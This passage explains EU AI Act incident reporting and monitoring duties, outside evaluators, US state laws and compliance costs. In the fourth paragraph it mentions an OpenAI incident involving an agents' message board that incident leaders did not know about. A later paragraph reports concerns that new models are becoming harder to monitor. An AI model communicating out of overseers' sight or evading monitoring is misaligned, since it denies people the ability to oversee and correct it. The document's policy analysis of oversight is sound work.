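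The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of an incident, so on their own they reward ignorance. But Article 72 requires the developer to collect data "actively and systematically", which makes failing to look a breach in itself. It is unclear whether the authorities will check. They would have to examine a developer's monitoring before anything goes wrong, because a lack of incident reports could mean either that the system works well or that nobody is monitoring it.

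Participants in NIST's workshops said that legal exposure already discourages reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability as two aims of incident reports, and these can conflict. Authorities get earlier warnings if companies can safely report problems they are unsure about, but affected people may reasonably object if a company avoids all consequences by reporting its own fault. Reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves, while still making them fully compensate the people harmed, would partly meet both aims.

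### The most advanced models and outside evaluators

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Under the code, developers should keep monitoring a model after release and give independent outside evaluators access to it.

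It also asks each developer to define who oversees risks, who owns them, who provides support and monitoring, and who gives independent assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that these people need enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. An incident at OpenAI illustrates why this matters. When a second alert came in July 2026, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff did.

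The reporting deadlines are similar to those for high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

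The first tests of this system have begun. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case in which it was unclear whether the Act required a report. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

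The Commission still depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market.

California and New York have also passed laws on developers of the most advanced models. California's Senate Bill 53 gives them 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both laws also rely on the developer noticing the incident, and neither divides monitoring between a developer and an employer, so they wouldn't help the logistics firm's applicants.

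In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". Evaluators inside a company can examine logs and question engineers, and may learn more than a regulator would from a written report. But the company can restrict what they see, as OpenAI did when it set the period that METR and Redwood could investigate. An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to avoid conflict with it. A law could reduce both problems by guaranteeing access and letting a public authority appoint the auditor.

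### Burden, privacy and paper compliance

Companies complain most often about the cost. Lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they postponed the rules, and they extended several simplified procedures to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Article 72 also requires monitoring only in proportion to the risks. The cost falls further if the developer does most of the work once for all its customers. The €100,000 in the example comes to €2,000 each if 50 employers share it. But a developer with only three customers could struggle to pay for the same work, and strict rules might push it out of the market.

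Privacy is a more difficult objection, because CVs contain a lot of personal information and longer storage increases the damage from a leak. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would restrict political freedom, and mention the option of monitoring only high-risk industries and businesses that use autonomous agents. Monthly counts would be enough to detect many faults in the screening system, but they wouldn't show why it rejected a particular person, so someone still has to keep the individual records for a limited time. Stein and Dunlop also point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies, which suggests that authorities can monitor an industry without reading individual records.

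Critics also worry that companies will produce documents instead of monitoring their AI systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most medium-sized companies have rules on how long to keep data, but often can't prove that these rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An inspector could test this quickly by choosing a rejected job application from five months ago and asking for its score, the system version and the recruiter's decision.

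Where the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, there is no evidence yet on whether they work, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026. Experience in other industries is mixed. According to Stein and Dunlop, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should link information about how people use AI with records of incidents and their effects, because incident reports alone don't establish what caused the harm.

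Researchers could prepare for an evaluation now by measuring how often screening systems make serious mistakes and how long employers take to notice them. Without a baseline from before December 2027, they might not be able to tell whether a later rise in reported incidents meant that the systems had become worse or that companies had become better at finding faults.
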